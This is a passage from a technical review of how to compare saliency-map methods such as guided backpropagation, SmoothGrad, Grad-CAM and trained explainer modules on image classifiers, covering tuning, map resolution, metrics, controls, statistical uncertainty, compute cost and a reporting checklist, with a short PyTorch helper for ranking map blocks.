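Guided backpropagation scored higher than SmoothGrad in all four degradation columns. In the same paper, guided backpropagation's maps stayed similar even after much of the network was randomized, while SmoothGrad's changed considerably. Binder and colleagues later investigated this kind of conflict between the two tests. The degradation test covers only one class per image, so a map can score well by marking the features that the early layers extract, whichever class they support.

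### Comparisons from 2026

Recent papers on vision transformers have not filled the gaps. In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) list SmoothGrad among the methods extended to transformers but do not include it in their tables. They compare their method, GradSkip, with ten others, including RISE, several versions of LRP and a recent variant of Grad-CAM. None of the ten is a trained explainer like T-TAME or ViT-Shapley.

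Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, compare their method, BiCAM, with attention rollout, LRP and another method that combines attention with gradients. They compare ViT-Shapley's runtime but not its localisation or faithfulness scores. One reason they give is that its explainer could not scale to ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Covert and colleagues tested ViT-Shapley on at most 37 classes, so this is a real limitation for anyone who wants to use it on a standard ImageNet classifier.

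Su and Luo's other reason is that ViT-Shapley scored only 0.294 for faithfulness on ImageNette, while their own scores on ImageNet ranged from 0.27 to 0.38. Their score is the area under the curve when the least important patches are removed first, minus the area when the most important are removed first. Removing the least important patches first traces the insertion curve in reverse, so the 0.294 seems to be the difference between the insertion and deletion results of Covert and colleagues (0.985 − 0.691).

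That number is not comparable with theirs. Covert and colleagues removed patches from a classifier they had trained to cope with missing patches, so its confidence fell slowly and the differences stayed small. In their test, the same subtraction gives 0.19 for LRP, 0.18 for SmoothGrad with pixels and 0 for a random order. Su and Luo replaced patches with zeros and got 0.34 for LRP. ViT-Shapley therefore had the best score in its own test by a wide margin, and leaving it out does not show how it would compare with BiCAM.

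The only evidence comparing T-TAME with guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad is indirect. Grad-CAM beat both baselines in all four columns of Schulz and colleagues' degradation results, and T-TAME beat or roughly matched Grad-CAM on most measures. But these results come from different tests, and the ranking can change with the test. On ResNet-50, for example, Grad-CAM clearly beat T-TAME when the least important pixels were removed first. A direct comparison would take little compute. Computing SmoothGrad maps with 50 copies for T-TAME's 2,000 test images would take 100,000 forward and backward passes, while the RISE maps already in its ResNet-50 table took 16 million forward passes.

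## Setting up a fair comparison

Comparing a learned module with guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad takes little computation, but details of the set-up can determine which method wins, so it helps to settle them in a fixed order before looking at any test results.

### Fix the classifier and the class

Every method should explain the same frozen weights and receive images prepared the same way. If the learned method explains a fine-tuned copy of the classifier, as ViT-Shapley does, the baselines have to explain that copy too.

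Scores from two different classifiers are hard to compare. In *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Image Classification*, Shu (2025) trained classifiers with an extra penalty and applied the same explanation methods to the ordinary and penalised versions. The average insertion score was higher with the penalty in all 12 fine-grained settings, but on ResNet-50 with pet photographs, the deletion score got worse for every type of map. A classifier that was simply more confident would produce this pattern, because raising both curves improves the insertion score and worsens the deletion score. Reporting each score relative to a random order on the same classifier makes this effect easier to spot.

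Judging maps by eye is no safer, because denoising can make two different classifiers seem alike, as Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) warn in *SAM*. They compared maps of an ordinary ResNet-50 with the plain gradient of a ResNet-50 trained to resist small adversarial changes to its input. The average structural similarity to that gradient was 0.239 for the ordinary network's plain gradient and 0.377 for its guided backpropagation map. SmoothGrad also increased the similarity, by a factor of up to about 1.4. Some of the increase may only reflect cleaner maps, since noise lowers structural similarity.

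The next choice is which class to explain. Ntrougkas and colleagues explain the class that the classifier predicts, even if the image has a different label. This is a sensible default because a removal test then measures the decision the classifier made. A second run on photographs with two objects should explain the class of the other object.

A method that uses the class can outperform one that ignores it for that reason alone. In the breast MRI study by Poolpol and colleagues, gradient attention rollout had a deletion area of 0.336 (lower is better), compared with 0.407 for last-layer attention, which ignores the class. When they averaged the gradient method's maps over the three classes, its area rose to 0.409. A learned module with one map per class has the same advantage over guided backpropagation. Scoring the average of the module's maps over several classes shows how much of its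 lead comes from using the class.

Guided backpropagation in its original form is undefined on a network without ReLUs, so its entry in the results table should be blank. Nishankar and colleagues leave such entries blank for attention rollout, which they could compute on only one of their seven transformers. Shu lists guided backpropagation among the methods and ViT-B/32 among the networks, but a guided backpropagation result for a vision transformer means little unless the exact backward rule is stated. Averages across networks should include only those on which every method works. Otherwise, a method may score higher only because its average leaves out the difficult networks.

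### Tune the baselines on held-out images

Ntrougkas and colleagues used 2,000 ImageNet images to choose their module's loss weights, learning rate and number of epochs, and a separate 2,000 to test it. The baselines also need to be tuned, then tested on the same held-out images with the same metric. For SmoothGrad, one might try three noise levels and three ways of summarizing the gradients: the absolute value of the mean, the mean square and the variance. With 500 images and 50 noisy copies of each, these nine settings take 75,000 forward and backward passes, because the three summaries use the same gradients.

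Guided backpropagation has no noise level to set, but one still has to decide how to treat signs and combine the colour channels. In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) summed the absolute values over the channels, whereas TorchRay keeps the largest absolute value. Layer-wise relevance propagation also requires a choice of propagation rules. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), a longer version of the same study, reports that the method's scores can vary significantly with these rules.

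Choosing settings on the test images inflates the score of the setting chosen. Suppose nine settings are equally good and each average score has a standard error of 0.009. If the errors were independent, the highest of the nine scores would exceed the true value by about 0.013 on average. The inflation is smaller in practice because all the settings use the same images, but it can still matter when methods differ by 0.02.

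Settings also affect single images more than averages suggest. Bansal and colleagues tested occlusion maps on 1,735 ImageNet photographs. Changing the width of the covering patch by one pixel left the maps almost identical, but an image's localisation score typically varied by about 10% of the average. Such changes can cancel out over a dataset, but others shift the average. In LIME, changing the number of image segments moved the average insertion score about 130 times as much as changing the random seed. It is therefore fairer to tune the settings that shift the average and repeat the experiment with several seeds to measure the remaining variation.

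Rao and colleagues, for example, tuned SmoothGrad reasonably by trying noise levels from 1% to 30% and using the best one. A badly chosen noise level is therefore unlikely to explain its poor result in their comparison. However, they averaged over only 15 noisy copies of each image, fewer than the 50 or so that Smilkov and colleagues found useful.

### Bring the maps to a common resolution

On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM produces a map of 7 by 7 cells, each covering 32 by 32 pixels, while SmoothGrad gives every pixel its own value. Removing the top 10% of pixels therefore deletes a few solid areas with Grad-CAM and about 5,000 mostly scattered pixels with SmoothGrad. A classifier may react differently to these two kinds of damage even if both maps highlight the same object.

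Changing only the resolution of a method's maps can reverse its ranking against another method. Gkartzonika and colleagues trained L-CAM-Img on VGG-16 with feature maps of 14 by 14 cells and again with 7 by 7. With the highest-ranked half of the pixels kept, the average drop (lower is better) was 45.56% for the finer version and 37.37% for the coarser one. RISE, which used 7 by 7 masks, scored 42.42%, so it beat the finer version and lost to the coarser one. Gkartzonika and colleagues suggest that the module learns more easily from smaller feature maps. Another possible reason is that a coarser mask keeps larger connected areas of the picture.

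A simple remedy is to average every map within the same blocks and rank the blocks:

```
import torch
import torch.nn.functional as F

def to_blocks(s, cells=14):
    v = F.adaptive_avg_pool2d(s[None, None], cells).flatten()
    mix = torch.randperm(len(v), device=v.device)
    order = mix[v[mix].argsort()]
    rank = torch.empty_like(v)
    rank[order] = torch.arange(
        len(v), device=v.device, dtype=v.dtype)
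    rank = rank.view(1, 1, cells, cells)
    return F.interpolate(rank, size=s.shape[-2:])[0, 0]
```

Here `s` is a map the same size as the image. For a 224 by 224 image, the function returns 196 blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, each with its own rank. Passing the result to the earlier `deletion_area` with `steps=14` removes 14 whole blocks at a time. The random permutation breaks ties, which are common in Grad-CAM because it sets every negative cell to zero. Without the permutation, the order of those cells could depend on their position in the image.

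Scores are worth reporting at both the original and the common resolution. If a learned module beats SmoothGrad only at the original resolution, its cell size probably explains the lead.

Smoothness can have a similar effect. In a grid test that counts only positive importance, Rao and colleagues applied a Gaussian blur to the maps from integrated gradients and from the gradient multiplied by the input. On VGG11, integrated gradients with a wide blur located the target better than Grad-CAM. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores on individual images also rose, from 0.34 without a blur to as much as 0.80.

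A blur can help without using the classifier. For example, if the target photograph contains the contributions 3, −2, 3 and −2, and a second photograph contains 2, −3, 2 and −3, the target's share of the positive total is 6/(6 + 4) = 0.6. Blurring by averaging within each photograph gives 0.5 for the target and −0.5 for the other, so the share rises to 1. Taking absolute values first removes the signs that the blur relies on, so both averages are 2.5 and the share is 0.5.

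The benefit of blurring also depends on the network. Blurring the gradient multiplied by the input did not consistently help on ResNet18 or on a VGG11 with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's inputs. On grids where neighbouring photographs could not affect the output, blurring lowered the scores by spreading importance into those photographs. Rao and colleagues did not blur guided backpropagation or run pixel-removal tests, but Song and colleagues' retraining experiments suggest that blurring would improve scores there too. A comparison should therefore include a blurred version of each baseline, with the blur width chosen on held-out images.

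One can also compute every map at the same layer. At the last convolutional layer, integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input located the target about as well as Grad-CAM, so much of Grad-CAM's usual lead may come from explaining only the end of the network. Comparing maps at this layer does not work for guided backpropagation on ResNet18, because no ReLU lies between the last feature maps and the logit. The guided map therefore equals the plain gradient, which average pooling makes identical at every position.

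### Choose metrics that differ from the training loss

L-CAM-Img and T-TAME train on almost the same quantity that average drop measures, the class probability of the masked image. Suppose the original probability is 0.9. If training raises the masked probability from 0.6 to 0.8, the cross-entropy falls from 0.51 to 0.22 and the drop falls from 33% to 11%. For these methods, average drop therefore mainly measures whether the training generalizes to new images.

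Comparing the two versions of L-CAM gives a rough check on how much this matters. Only L-CAM-Img is trained on masked images, which the metric also uses. With the whole map as a mask, L-CAM-Img had the lower average drop on both VGG-16 (12.96% compared with 16.47%) and ResNet-50 (11.09% compared with 12.16%). Training on the metric would produce this result, although the versions may differ in other ways. With only the top 15% of pixels kept, L-CAM-Fm was slightly better on ResNet-50.

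Matching the loss to the metric does not guarantee a good score. When Gkartzonika and colleagues trained L-CAM-Img on cross-entropy alone, its average drop on VGG-16 worsened from 12.96% to 18.01%. Without a penalty on bright areas, its maps can be almost uniform, and rescaling them at test time turns small differences into dark regions that the module was not trained on.

Search-based methods such as that of Gu and colleagues optimise the insertion score directly, so a fair comparison needs at least one measure that no method optimised. For a module trained with black masks, this could be deletion with the removed pixels filled in by blurring or by ROAD's imputation, along with a two-object or grid test for class sensitivity. Scores based on object outlines belong in a separate column because they measure plausibility. A metric that matches a method's training loss can stay in the table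 if it is labelled as such.

Choosing one main metric in advance prevents selective reporting, since even closely related measures can disagree. In the breast MRI study, Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout tied on the full deletion curve, but gradient attention rollout did better over the first 30% (0.110 compared with 0.117, where lower is better). When the replacement was the darkest value in each scan, Grad-CAM did better on the full curve (0.323 compared with 0.327). All these gaps are small, and a researcher who picked the metric after seeing the results could name either method the winner.

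### Add controls

A control is a map whose shortcomings are known in advance. If it scores well, the metric depends on something other than how the classifier works:

| Control | What it uses | What a good score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Random map | Nothing | Removing almost anything disrupts the classifier |
| Edge detector | The image | Outlines alone are enough for a good score |
| Centred blob | Nothing | A compact area in the middle is enough |
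| Plain gradient | The classifier and the image | Extra processing may add little |
| Map of another image | The method's typical map | The map's usual shape and brightness are enough |

The random map should use the same block size as the other methods. The edge detector matters most as a comparison for guided backpropagation, because the two produce similar pictures.

The centred blob can be a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about a quarter of the image's width. It is especially useful for testing learned modules, which may have learned only that ImageNet objects are usually near the middle. If a module scores only slightly better than the blob, one can repeat the test on images whose objects lie near an edge.

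Comparing each method with the plain gradient shows how much SmoothGrad's averaging or the guided rule adds to an ordinary backward pass. Another control replaces an image's map with one the same method produced for a different image of the same class. The replacement keeps everything typical of the method except its response to the image being explained. If the swap hardly changes the score, the method is not explaining individual decisions.

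### Report the uncertainty

Both methods should explain the same images, so their scores can be subtracted image by image. Suppose a learned module beats SmoothGrad by 0.03 on average over 500 images, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2. The standard error is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009. The 95% confidence interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.012 to 0.048. The gain is probably real, but it could be less than half as large as reported.

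Ignoring the pairing can hide such a gain. If each method's scores have a standard deviation of 0.25 and the correlation between the two methods' scores is 0.68, their differences have the standard deviation of 0.2 assumed above. Treating the scores as independent samples raises the standard deviation of the difference to 0.35 and gives an interval from about −0.001 to 0.061, which includes zero. The two methods' error bars can therefore overlap even when the paired difference is clear.

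Estimating the average difference to within 0.01 takes about 1,540 images at this level of variation. With 2,000 images, the margin of error would be just under 0.009, or 0.9 percentage points. T-TAME and Grad-CAM differed by only 0.03 points on ResNet-50 when the mask kept the top 15% of pixels, which is too small a difference to rank them unless their results varied far less between images.

A second module trained from a different random start might score differently, and an interval across images does not capture this variation, so it is best to train at least three modules and report the spread. SmoothGrad needs several noise seeds for the same reason. Without repeated runs, one can describe the differences as Shu does, as "descriptive matched point estimates, not significance claims".

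Running many comparisons also makes false positives more likely. With 12 independent tests at the 5% level and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result is 46%. Naming the main metric in advance helps, and the remaining tests need a correction, such as dividing the 5% threshold by the number of those tests.

### Count the whole cost

SmoothGrad with 50 copies on 5,000 images takes 250,000 forward and 250,000 backward passes. A trained module takes 5,000 forward passes, plus its training. If forward and backward passes take about equally long, reporting only the time per map would make the module look 100 times faster.

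Including training changes the comparison. Gkartzonika and colleagues trained L-CAM for 25 epochs on ResNet-50. With 1.3 million images per epoch and about three passes per image, training takes about 97.5 million passes, 195 times as many as SmoothGrad needs for the 5,000 images. L-CAM would have to explain about 985,000 images before it saved computation. Training it may be worthwhile for a service that explains every prediction, but not for a single audit.

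The tables in the L-CAM paper list one forward pass each for L-CAM and Grad-CAM, which omits Grad-CAM's backward pass and L-CAM's training. Gu and colleagues give a more complete count that includes the forward passes their method uses to select regions. A full account also includes tuning and, for methods that alter the classifier, the extra training. Shu reports that the penalty multiplied training time by about 2.4 and doubled memory use, but did not change the computation needed to use the classifier.

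The compute comparison also depends on how many classes are explained, because T-TAME produces maps for all classes in one pass, while SmoothGrad needs another set of backward passes for each class. Some passes take longer than others, so it helps to report running times, hardware and batch size alongside the pass counts.

Testing the maps can take more computation than making them. With 14 removal steps, each deletion curve takes 15 forward passes. Ten methods on 5,000 images therefore need 750,000 passes, and adding insertion curves doubles the total.

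### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item reporting checklist for attribution studies. It rests on five choices that define an attribution: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference image, the path from the reference to the image, the distribution of perturbations, and the rule for passing importance through the network. For comparisons between a learned module and these baselines, a report should state:

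- Classifier: the architecture, source of the weights, accuracy and image preparation.
- Class: whether the maps explain the predicted class, the label or another class, which methods take the class into account, and whether gradients start from the logit.
- Guided backpropagation: the activation functions it overrides, the result of a check that the override works, and the networks on which it is undefined.
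- SmoothGrad: the type of map it averages, the noise level as a share of the pixel range, the number of copies, and the way it summarises them.
- Learned module: the training images, epochs, loss and masking colour, and the number of separately trained modules.
- Tuning: every setting tried for every method, the held-out images and the metric used to choose.
- Map processing: the treatment of signs and colour channels, the resolution, and any blurring, clipping, rescaling or tie-breaking.
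- Metrics: the main metric, the replacement for removed pixels, the step size, and any overlap with a training loss or search objective.
- Controls: the scores of the random map, edge detector, centred blob and plain gradient, in the same table as the other methods.
- Uncertainty: the number of images, the paired intervals, the spread across seeds and training runs, and the number of comparisons.
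- Cost: the forward and backward passes for tuning, training and explaining, with running times and hardware.
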